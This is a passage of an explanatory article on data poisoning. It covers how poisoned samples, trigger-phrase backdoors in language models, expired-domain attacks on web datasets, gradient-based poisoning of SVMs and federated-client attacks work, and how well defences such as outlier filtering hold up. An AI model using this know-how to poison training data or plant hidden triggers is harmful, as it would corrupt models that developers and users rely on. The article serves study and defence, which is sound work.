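# Data poisoning in centralized training: how small fractions of poisoned samples change model behaviour

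## What is data poisoning, and how is its amount measured?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a way to get altered text, images or labels into the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

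In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on large text collections that contained a few hundred poisoned documents. When the researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter model the opening of a scientific paper, it continued in fluent English about doses of immunosuppressant drugs. When they added a short trigger phrase to the same opening, the model produced unrelated words and symbols from several languages. A user who never typed the phrase would have had no reason to suspect that the model was poisoned. These samples were published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

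### How examples shape a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. An image classifier learns in much the same way from pictures paired with labels. The algorithm applies this correction to every example, regardless of who created it.

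A backdoor can coexist with normal behaviour because its trigger is rare. Suppose that a rare phrase comes before random text in every training document where it occurs. Raising the probability of random text after that phrase reduces the model's error on those documents and barely affects its error on others. NIST includes rarity in its definition because a trigger that appeared in everyday use would degrade the model's ordinary performance and raise suspicion. The same mechanism works on images. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch.

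In centralized training, one party collects all the data and trains the model. In federated learning, many parties train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send a corrupted update, which NIST classes as model poisoning because it acts on the parameters directly. People whose text or images end up in a centralized training set can't access the parameters and can influence only the data.

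Large language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, mainly text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning follows, on much smaller sets of instructions and good answers. Developers then often collect preference data by having people compare two answers and pick the better one. They train a separate reward model on those choices and use its scores to adjust the main model. NIST describes the web text as large in quantity but low in quality, and the later data as smaller in quantity but higher in quality. A web page may reach pretraining without anyone at the developer having read it. To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker would often have to infiltrate the outside contractors who supply it. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning web text.

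The word "centralized" can describe how a dataset is published or how a model is trained. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, use it in the first sense. Their "centralized dataset" is a hosted snapshot that users download whole, such as the periodic copies of Wikipedia or of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their "distributed dataset" is a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the content anew from those addresses. A developer who downloads images from a distributed dataset and trains on them in one data centre is still doing centralized training.

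### What the attacker is trying to achieve

An availability attack lowers a model's overall performance. In an early example, which NIST dates to 2008, attackers created spam containing long sequences of words typical of legitimate mail, so that a spam filter retrained on it began to block real messages. Because the decline is general, a developer can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance metrics.

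A targeted attack changes a model's output only on particular inputs or subjects. The attacker may want the model to misidentify one person's photograph or give wrong answers about one company. Once the model is in use, an ordinary photograph or question is enough to produce the wrong output.

In a backdoor attack, the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, so somebody has to put the trigger there. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives later. The trigger also helps hide the attack, because a developer who does not know it is unlikely to include it in a test.

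Writers define these categories differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides poisoning into availability attacks and "integrity" attacks, and counts backdoors as integrity attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) says a backdoor can count as a special case of a targeted attack. NIST's own chapter on generative AI uses "targeted poisoning" for an attack triggered by a particular word in the user's query, which is a backdoor under the definitions above. Souly and colleagues call the gibberish experiment a denial-of-service attack, which suggests an availability attack, but it is a backdoor because the model works normally for everyone who does not supply the trigger. Its results therefore don't show how much poison it takes to make a model worse for all its users.

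### How researchers measure success

The natural measure of an availability attack is the fall in accuracy on clean test inputs, compared with a model trained without poison. Clean accuracy is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because a well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should report the attack success rate alongside clean accuracy. It also cites benchmark results in which attack strength varied substantially with the training procedure, model architecture and dataset, so a success rate measured in one set-up may not carry over to another.

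The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, those test inputs contain the trigger. Taken alone, the number can mislead. In a second experiment Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. A model that wrote German all the time would score a perfect 100% on attack success, and nobody would call that a backdoor. The researchers therefore reported two more figures:

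- *Clean accuracy* is the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model stays in English.
- *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of outputs in which the model stays in English after a phrase that resembles the trigger but differs from it. A low value would mean that the model had learned something vaguer than the attacker intended, perhaps a reaction to any odd phrase at the end of a prompt.

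A covert and precise backdoor scores high on all of them.

Gibberish is harder to count as a yes or a no, so for that attack the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability given to the i-th token in view of the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model were guessing among 50 equally likely options each time. Fluent text scores low and random text scores high.

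The test used 300 text excerpts, each with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of what the model wrote next. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly degraded by then. They judged this threshold by eye, but the results did not depend on it, since the average rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in every model size trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. In Anthropic's charts, the perplexity of outputs without the trigger stayed below about 50 for the smallest model and below about 30 for the two largest, while that of triggered outputs reached several hundred. Perplexity suits this attack because the attack is meant to make the model write random text. It would not help detect a backdoor that made a model give fluent but false answers.

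### Counts, rates and what they are shares of

Figures such as "a few percent", "0.01%" and "250 documents" are used for different kinds of claim, though writing about poisoning often presents them side by side as if they were on one scale.

The same poisoning rate can describe an easy attack or a hopeless one, depending on the size of the dataset. Rates of "a few percent" usually refer to labelled datasets of modest size. Three percent of 50,000 images is 1,500, which one determined person could prepare, but three percent of 400 million is 12 million.

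The figure of 0.01% is also a rate, but in its best-known use it measures how much of a dataset an attacker could control. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of image links with captions, by buying expired web domains for $60. Going by the datasets' nominal sizes, that is about 40,000 or 70,000 images. This calculation is based on domain prices and does not show whether altering that many images would change a trained model. For that, the paper relies on training runs from earlier work, in which attacks needed 0.01% of the data and in some cases only 0.001%.

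A poison count, such as "250 documents", gives the number of poisoned samples without the size of the dataset. Using a count alone makes sense only if dataset size has little effect on the result. Souly and colleagues argue that this holds for the backdoors they tested, whereas earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data.

Dividing the number of poisoned tokens by the total tokens in the corpus converts a count of poisoned documents into a rate. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, had a Chinchilla-optimal dataset of about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of it. For the largest model, with 260 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.00016%. The last column of the table gives the number of such documents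 an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the tokens, the rate assumed in earlier pretraining experiments.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

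The attacker's work grows about twenty-two-fold from the top row to the bottom if an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, but stays the same if it needs a fixed number of poisoned samples.

A poisoning rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. The percentages in the table are shares of tokens, and the share of documents would be different if poisoned documents were longer or shorter than the rest. For example, if the clean documents in the 12-billion-token corpus averaged 600 tokens, there would be about 20 million of them, and 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.00125% of the documents but 0.0035% of the tokens. A count of poisoned documents also ignores their length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was certain of getting one web page into a training set could make that page longer.

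### Prompt injection and accidental noise

Data poisoning happens during training, whereas prompt injection targets a model that has already been trained. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the model's input, such as a web page that a chatbot opens to answer a question. The same page could be used for either attack. If a developer trains a model on a crawled copy of the page, any effect is stored in the model's parameters and remains after the page is deleted. If a chatbot only reads the page, the instructions act through the input and the parameters do not change. NIST therefore lists the two attacks under different attacker capabilities: control of training data and control of the resources that a model takes in at run time. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also separates poisoning from jailbreaks, which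 are mostly prompts written to get past a model's safety training. An attack can still combine these techniques. Anthropic gives the example of a website that contains a backdoor's trigger, which makes a poisoned model unusable when it retrieves the page.

Data poisoning differs from accidental error, which models tolerate well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. Random errors are spread across all the classes, so the correct label remains slightly more common than any single wrong one. Networks also tolerated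 errors that favoured particular classes, until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the right one. More noise did require more correctly labelled data: to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 correct labels at a ratio of ten random labels to one correct label, and 10,000 at fifty to one. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that no adversary had produced the noise.

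Language models show a similar tolerance. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with 124 million parameters, on web text mixed with random tokens. Prediction error on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Performance on later tasks did not always track this error. When the noise was 5% and came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks fell from 71.2% to 69.8% with a simple linear classifier, but held steady with a slightly larger classifier.

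In Ru and colleagues' noise experiment, making a fifth of the training data gibberish barely raised prediction error on clean text, whereas in the backdoor experiment, gibberish documents amounting to 0.00016% of the tokens were enough to create a backdoor. The experiments used models of different sizes and measured different things, but their results do not conflict. The noise had no consistent link to anything in normal text, so the models could keep it separate from their predictions about normal text. The poisoned documents, however, tied gibberish to one specific phrase. Prediction error on clean text would also barely rise in a model with a backdoor, because clean text does not contain the trigger.

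## What are attackers assumed to know and control?

Researchers state what they assume about the attacker in a threat model. For data poisoning, they have to specify what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, at which stage the attacker acts and how much poison the attacker can place. In the gibberish experiment, Souly and colleagues let the attacker write every word of the poisoned documents. An attacker who can replace a picture on a website but not its caption has less control, so the same share of poisoned data may achieve less.

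Most of the standard names come from the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. It has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, although that is the figure people usually quote.

### Control, knowledge and timing

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Data poisoning requires *training data control*, the ability to insert or modify training samples. A backdoor also requires *testing data control*, the ability to alter the inputs that the finished model receives. *Model control* is control over the model's parameters, and *source code control* is control over the training program or a library it uses. *Query access* lets an attacker send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs. The sixth, *label limit*, is a restriction under which the attacker cannot choose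 the labels on the poisoned samples.

An attacker who controls labels can insert a few mislabelled samples. Without that control, the attacker has to alter a sample's content so that it teaches the model something false despite its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic case. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors planted by attackers who can change the labels.

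A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them but may be able to query the model. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to find the worst case. An attacker who poisons pretraining data cannot query the model, because it does not exist yet. They can craft poison against a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Partial access is sometimes enough, as in the attacks Li and colleagues describe on models that combine text and images, where the attacker poisons only the image-processing component.

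The timing of an attack affects whether the attacker can watch the results and try again. Vassilev and colleagues describe three incidents in which attackers could do this. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after less than 24 hours of contact with users. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal to misclassify that family. In each case, the attackers acted after the system was released and relied on it to keep learning from new data. An attacker who plants text for a future pretraining run gets no feedback until the developer has trained and released the model.

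### What a percentage leaves out

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers within one test framework. The feature collision attack, from Shafahi and colleagues (2018), alters images so that the network's internal representations of them nearly match its representation of a chosen target image. The convex polytope attack, from Zhu and colleagues (2019), uses several poisoned images whose representations surround the target's. The other two attacks, from Turner and colleagues (2018) and Saha and colleagues (2019), plant backdoors without changing any labels.

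The table lists these attacks alongside more recent work. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retested image attacks with a fully informed attacker. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on instruction data that contained a few poisoned pairs. The first four rows describe the set-ups as Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt them. All four use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

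| Study | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Stage | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Pixels, not labels | The exact pretrained network | Fine-tuning of the whole network | 50 of 50,000 images (0.1%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pixels, not labels | The exact pretrained network | Fine-tuning of the last layer | 5 of 500 images (1%) |
| Turner and colleagues | Pixels, not labels; adds a trigger later | A different network from the victim's | Training from scratch | 500 of 50,000 images (1%) |
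| Saha and colleagues | Pixels, not labels; adds a trigger later | The exact pretrained network | Fine-tuning of the last layer | 800 of 50,000 images (1.6%) |
| Xu and colleagues | Pixels, not labels | Data, architecture, training method | Mainly training from scratch | 1% of images |
| Carlini and colleagues | Images at listed addresses, not captions | The published list of addresses | Before users download the data | 0.01% of images for $60 |
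| Souly and colleagues | Adds whole documents; adds a trigger later | Nothing specific to the model | Pretraining | 250 documents (0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens) |
| Sun and colleagues | Adds instruction-answer pairs | The target task | Fine-tuning | 10 pairs added to 1,000 (about 1%; 1.8% of tokens) |

The budget is 1% in four rows, which amounts to anywhere from five images to 500. The percentage also doesn't show how concentrated the poison is. In the four older attacks, all the poisoned images came from a single class. Both the five images in the convex polytope set-up and the 500 in Turner and colleagues' backdoor attack made up 1% of the dataset but 10% of their class.

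The gap is even wider in the fine-tuning experiment, where Sun and colleagues drew their 1,000 clean pairs from 20 other tasks. The ten poisoned pairs were therefore about 1% of the dataset but *all* of its examples of the task the attacker targeted. The same 1% would probably be less effective against a developer whose data already contained good examples of that task.

Attackers who poison the same percentage of a dataset can also have different powers. Carlini and colleagues cite training runs to show that poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough. The attacker in those runs could rewrite both the images and their captions, whereas someone who buys expired domains controls only the images.

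### Retesting attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in conditions close to the original ones, averaging results over 100 trials with randomly chosen target pictures, classes and trained networks. The original papers had been less thorough. The feature collision experiments, for example, had 30 trials each and mostly used frogs as the class to alter and aeroplanes as the target class. The reproduced attacks still had success rates between 69% and 92%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

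Routine data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops training images, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to about 19%. Saha and colleagues' backdoor fell from 69% to 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a variant of the older AlexNet. All three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on architectures other than the one their poisons were crafted for. Feature collision succeeded 7% of the time when the target picture was mirrored, so it is unlikely to hide a physical object that a camera may see from any angle.

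Some of the "clean" poisons were also visibly damaged. In one example, feature collision had made a cat unrecognisable. The researchers therefore let each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by at most 8, and every attack became less effective.

When they held the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the number of training images, attack success showed no consistent trend. The curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed, so which attack looked stronger depended on dataset size. This is good evidence against comparing attacks by a budget stated only as a percentage, though it does not establish that a fixed count of poisoned images would be a better measure for these attacks.

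The resulting benchmark gives every attack the same limit on visible change and the same randomly assigned targets. In one test, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In another, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope and Witches' Brew. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

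| Attack | Original set-up, rebuilt | New last layer, network known | New last layer, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Saha and colleagues' backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26 |

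Bullseye polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the attacker did not know the network. The low figures for training from scratch do not hold in every setting. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, the same attack reached 44% from scratch with only 250 poisoned images when the attacker's network had the same architecture as the victim's. The limit on visible change also matters less for data that nobody looks at. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on uncurated web datasets do not have to be hidden from human annotators, so an attacker there could make much cruder changes than the benchmark allows.

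Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching, the method used in Witches' Brew, with the same 1% budget and dataset, again training from scratch. It succeeded 78.94% of the time, compared with 26% in the benchmark. Their attacker knew the clean data, the architecture and the training method, whereas the benchmark averaged results over three architectures and showed the attacker only one. The attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole difference, since Xu and colleagues also trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200 and targeted only pictures of aeroplanes.

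Their average covers 100 pictures, each aimed at all nine wrong classes, with eight trials per combination. The attack worked every time in 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. To find out which pictures were hard to attack, the researchers trained M clean models from different starting points for N passes each and counted how often the models classified a picture correctly:

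ergodic prediction accuracy = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N).

For CIFAR-10, they used 100 models and 40 passes, which gives 4,000 predictions per picture. Among the pictures that clean models classified most reliably, attack success fell as low as 47.28% for some of the classes the attacker wanted the model to output. Among those they classified least reliably, it was 93.83%. An attacker who will accept any error can choose a picture that is easy to attack, but one who needs a particular face or product misclassified cannot, so averages over random targets describe neither situation well.

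There is still little systematic evidence on attackers who know only part of the system. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a September 2026 comparison of two attacks, leaves partial knowledge and clean-label poisoning to future work.

### Outsiders and federated participants

In centralized training, outsiders can influence only the data. The developer holds every sample and can in principle inspect or delete any of them, but Schwarzschild and colleagues consider it often infeasible to properly vet datasets with millions of entries.

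In federated learning, each of n participants, or clients, returns an update Δ, the difference between its newly trained parameters and the ones it received from the server. In the simplest scheme, the server adds the average of these updates to the parameters θ:

θ_new = θ + η × (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n,

where η is the server's learning rate. The server never sees the data. A dishonest client can poison its own data and then train normally, or it can skip training and send whatever Δ it likes. Multiplying a harmful update by n cancels the dilution that averaging would otherwise cause. The author of a poisoned web page has no comparable lever. Servers can respond with norm-bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ, so that one client contributes at most τ/n to the average. Taking part also brings knowledge, since the server sends each selected client the current model.

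Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had assumed far too many dishonest clients. Leading attacks allowed for up to 25%, which would mean 250 million compromised devices for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered two threat models practical: clients that poison their data in advance without knowing the model, and clients that read the current model and send harmful updates during training. They tested the data attack with 0.1% of clients and the update attack with 0.01%, which for Gboard would still be 1 million and 100,000 devices, respectively.

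Under plain averaging, availability attacks did modest damage with poisoned data and more with poisoned updates. Accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when only 0.01% of clients sent poisoned updates. On CIFAR-10, the same two attacks lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and 82.9% respectively. With defences such as norm-bounding, even 1% of dishonest clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Data poisoning did not work where the clients were up to a hundred contracted organisations, such as banks or hospitals.

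These percentages are shares of clients, and they can't be converted into shares of samples because one client may hold far more data than another. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client could contribute was an effective defence against data poisoning. For centralized web datasets, the share of samples an attacker could realistically poison depends on how many pages or images an outsider can alter, and one estimate comes from the $60 purchase of expired domains.

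Later work broadly supports their view of availability attacks but leaves more doubt about defences. Vassilev and colleagues still say that such attacks on federated learning usually require a large percentage of clients, but warn that a determined attacker can design updates that pass the server's checks. They add that clipping updates or adding privacy noise gives only partial protection and usually reduces accuracy. Most backdoors in federated models fade if the dishonest clients stop taking part regularly, although attackers can make them more durable by placing them in little-used parameters. An attacker who poisons a centralized dataset does not need to keep taking part, because the developer stores the poisoned samples and may train on them several times.

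## How much poison does it take to lower overall accuracy?

An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everyone has to outweigh the influence of the clean data, because ordinary inputs resemble the clean examples. A backdoor attack doesn't have to do this, because it leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact. Statisticians studied how a few bad values distort an estimate decades before anyone attacked a machine-learning model, and work on poisoned language models still builds on the simplest of their statistical models.

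### Averages and worst cases

The statistician Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, describes a dataset as a mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of the clean data, Q is the distribution of the bad data and ε is the share of bad data. The average of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the average of P plus ε times the average of Q. If clean values average 10 and 1% of the data is bad with an average of 1,000, the overall average is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. If the bad values average 100,000, the overall average is about 1,010, although the bad share is still 1%. A tiny share can therefore move an average any distance unless something limits how extreme the bad values may be. The median is much harder to move. When 1% of the data is bad and all of it lies at the high end, the median only rises from the 50th to about the 50.5th percentile of the clean values.

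Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a stronger opponent with unlimited computing power and access to everything the learning algorithm has done so far. Against this opponent, a learner cannot guarantee an error below e once the malicious share of the examples reaches e/(1 + e). For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that this limit holds for any nontrivial class of rules, however much training data the learner has.

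A spam filter shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one kind of email makes up 5% of real mail, and two possible rules disagree only on whether that kind is spam. The filter trains on 10,000 emails, of which 476 are poisoned. The other 9,524 include about 476 emails of the disputed kind, with correct labels. If the attacker makes all 476 poisoned emails the disputed kind and gives them the opposite label, the two labels are tied and the data contain no evidence for one rule over the other. Whichever rule the filter adopts, it could be wrong about 5% of real mail. Collecting more emails at the same poisoning rate doesn't break the tie. A filter that flipped a coin for each disputed email would be wrong about 2.5% of real mail on average, so the limit applies to learners that commit to one answer.

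Rolnick and colleagues measured neural networks' tolerance for random labels, and there are similar results in theory. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when each label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong.

Kearns and Li's limit describes how much damage a worst-case attacker can do to even the best possible learner. The damage to learners used in practice can be far greater.

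### Moving a single training example

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that keeps the widest possible margin between them. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Adding a single support vector in the right place can shift the boundary.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, developed a way to search for that place. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and has a separate validation set on which to measure the damage. The label of the poisoned example stays fixed during the search and only its content changes:

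1. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the label of the other.
2. The attacker trains the SVM on the clean data plus this example.
3. The attacker calculates how the validation loss would change if the example moved slightly in any direction.
4. The attacker moves the example a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then returns to step 2. The search ends when the loss has almost stopped rising.

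The quantity that the attacker tries to increase is the hinge loss,

L(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)),

where x is the poisoned example, f is the SVM trained with it, and yₖ is the correct label (+1 or −1) of the validation example xₖ. The loss is zero for validation examples that lie safely on the correct side of the boundary and grows as they move to the wrong side.

Step 3 is the difficult one because the poisoned example affects the loss only through the retrained SVM. An SVM's solution changes smoothly as a training example moves, as long as the same examples remain support vectors. Biggio and colleagues used this to derive a formula for the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The procedure can stop at a local maximum, so it may not find the most harmful example.

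They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they showed, adding one image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search blurred the original digit to look more like the class on its false label, for example by straightening the lower stroke of a 7 until it looked more like a 1. Only flipping the label of a random image raised the error much less. Over repeated runs, the error rose steadily as the attacker added more images, though it varied widely from run to run.

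One image in 101 is a poisoning rate of just under 1%, but the result is little evidence of what 1% would do to a large dataset. With so few clean images, one example can have unusual influence, and the experiment included no check for suspicious data. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would seldom know the training set, and suggest that the attacker could use a similar dataset instead, citing the 2008 spam-filter attack by Nelson and colleagues.

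### What happens when the developer removes outliers

One defence is to delete examples that look unlike the rest of their class. If a filter removes every example farther than a distance r from the true average of its class, poison with share ε can move that average by at most about ε × r. Without a filter, a single poisoned example can in some cases change a model arbitrarily (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*).

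They wanted to know the most damage that any attack could do to a linear SVM after filtering. Their answer rests on a bound that holds for every model θ:

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example the filter would accept).

The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test data behave alike and that the filter removes little of value. ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so "30%" means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the whole dataset. The defender is safe if some model fits the clean data well and has a low loss on every example that could pass the filter. Whether such a model exists depends on the dataset.

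Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of a filter based on the true class averages, which the attacker could not influence. The filter removed examples that were too far from their class average, either overall or along the line joining the two averages. On two image datasets, one of the digits 1 and 7 and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the test error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On IMDB, a dataset of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the label, and the two classes were not well separated, which made many poisoned examples possible that passed the filter but distorted the model.

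A real developer has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that did the same, the digit dataset remained safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error rose from 1% to 40%. The poison had moved the average of one class, which tilted the line along which the filter measured distance. The filter then accepted examples that it would have rejected using averages from clean data.

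In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied smaller attacks, with at most 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. They tested five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class. Two used distance from the class averages, much as before. The others removed examples that the model fitted badly, that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data, or that lay far from their nearest neighbours. They tried each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it caused substantial damage against all five.

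The table gives their results for a linear SVM. The figures for the two image datasets come from the first of their three attacks, a stronger version of Biggio and colleagues' gradient method.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features per example | Poisoned examples at 3% | Error without poison | Error with poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | about 390 | 0.7% | little changed |
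| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 54 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 5,116 | about 124 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 750 | 11.9% | 29% |

The number of poisoned examples does not explain these differences. About 390 barely affected the digit classifier, while about 124 raised the spam filter's error eightfold. The two text datasets, which had more features than training examples, had the largest increases in error. Even 1% poison raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 13%. With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, poison makes up 2.9% of the training set. At that share, Kearns and Li's limit rules out only a guarantee of less than 3% error. The spam filter's accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, so most of the damage probably came from how a linear SVM learns rather than from unavoidable ambiguity in the data.

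Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them, and a basic gradient attack never pushed the spam filter's error above 10%. The stronger attacks worked partly because they placed poisoned examples close together. A filter that looks for isolated examples will not flag one that has close neighbours, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues proved that an attack on a two-class SVM is just as effective with copies of only two distinct examples, one per class, provided that the region the filter accepts stays fixed and has no dents or holes. In their tests, the nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on patterns of variation contributed almost nothing to the defence, but the limit on distance from the class average was essential. Penalising large parameters limits the influence of any single example, but it could increase the damage because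 the model became less able to fit the poison and still classify the clean data correctly.

These experiments favour the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. They also used linear models trained to reach the single best solution for their data. Training a large neural network is not guaranteed to find such a solution, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

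### Language models and the power law

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage in language models. They trained models similar to the open OLMo family, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text mixed with different shares of poisoned tokens. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and schedule. They then compared perplexity on held-out clean text:

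Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1.

If the clean model had a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 20.4, Δ would be 2%.

The poisoned documents were short chat exchanges in which a fixed trigger came before either random characters or a French translation of English text. Such documents are meant to create a backdoor, but the researchers measured how they affected the model's performance on text without the trigger, so the results describe the side effects of backdoor-style poison. An attacker who designed every document to damage ordinary performance, as Koh and colleagues did for classifiers, might do more harm with the same share of poisoned data.

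Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies to study general degradation. Such rates are hard for an outsider to reach. Halder and colleagues' 774-million-parameter model trained on 16.5 billion tokens, and poisoning 1% of those would take about 98,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

Elementary calculus predicts how Δ should depend on the poisoning rate. In the simplest case, a model has one parameter θ, the clean data give it a loss of θ², and the poison gives it a loss of (θ − d)². The combined loss is

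(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − d)²,

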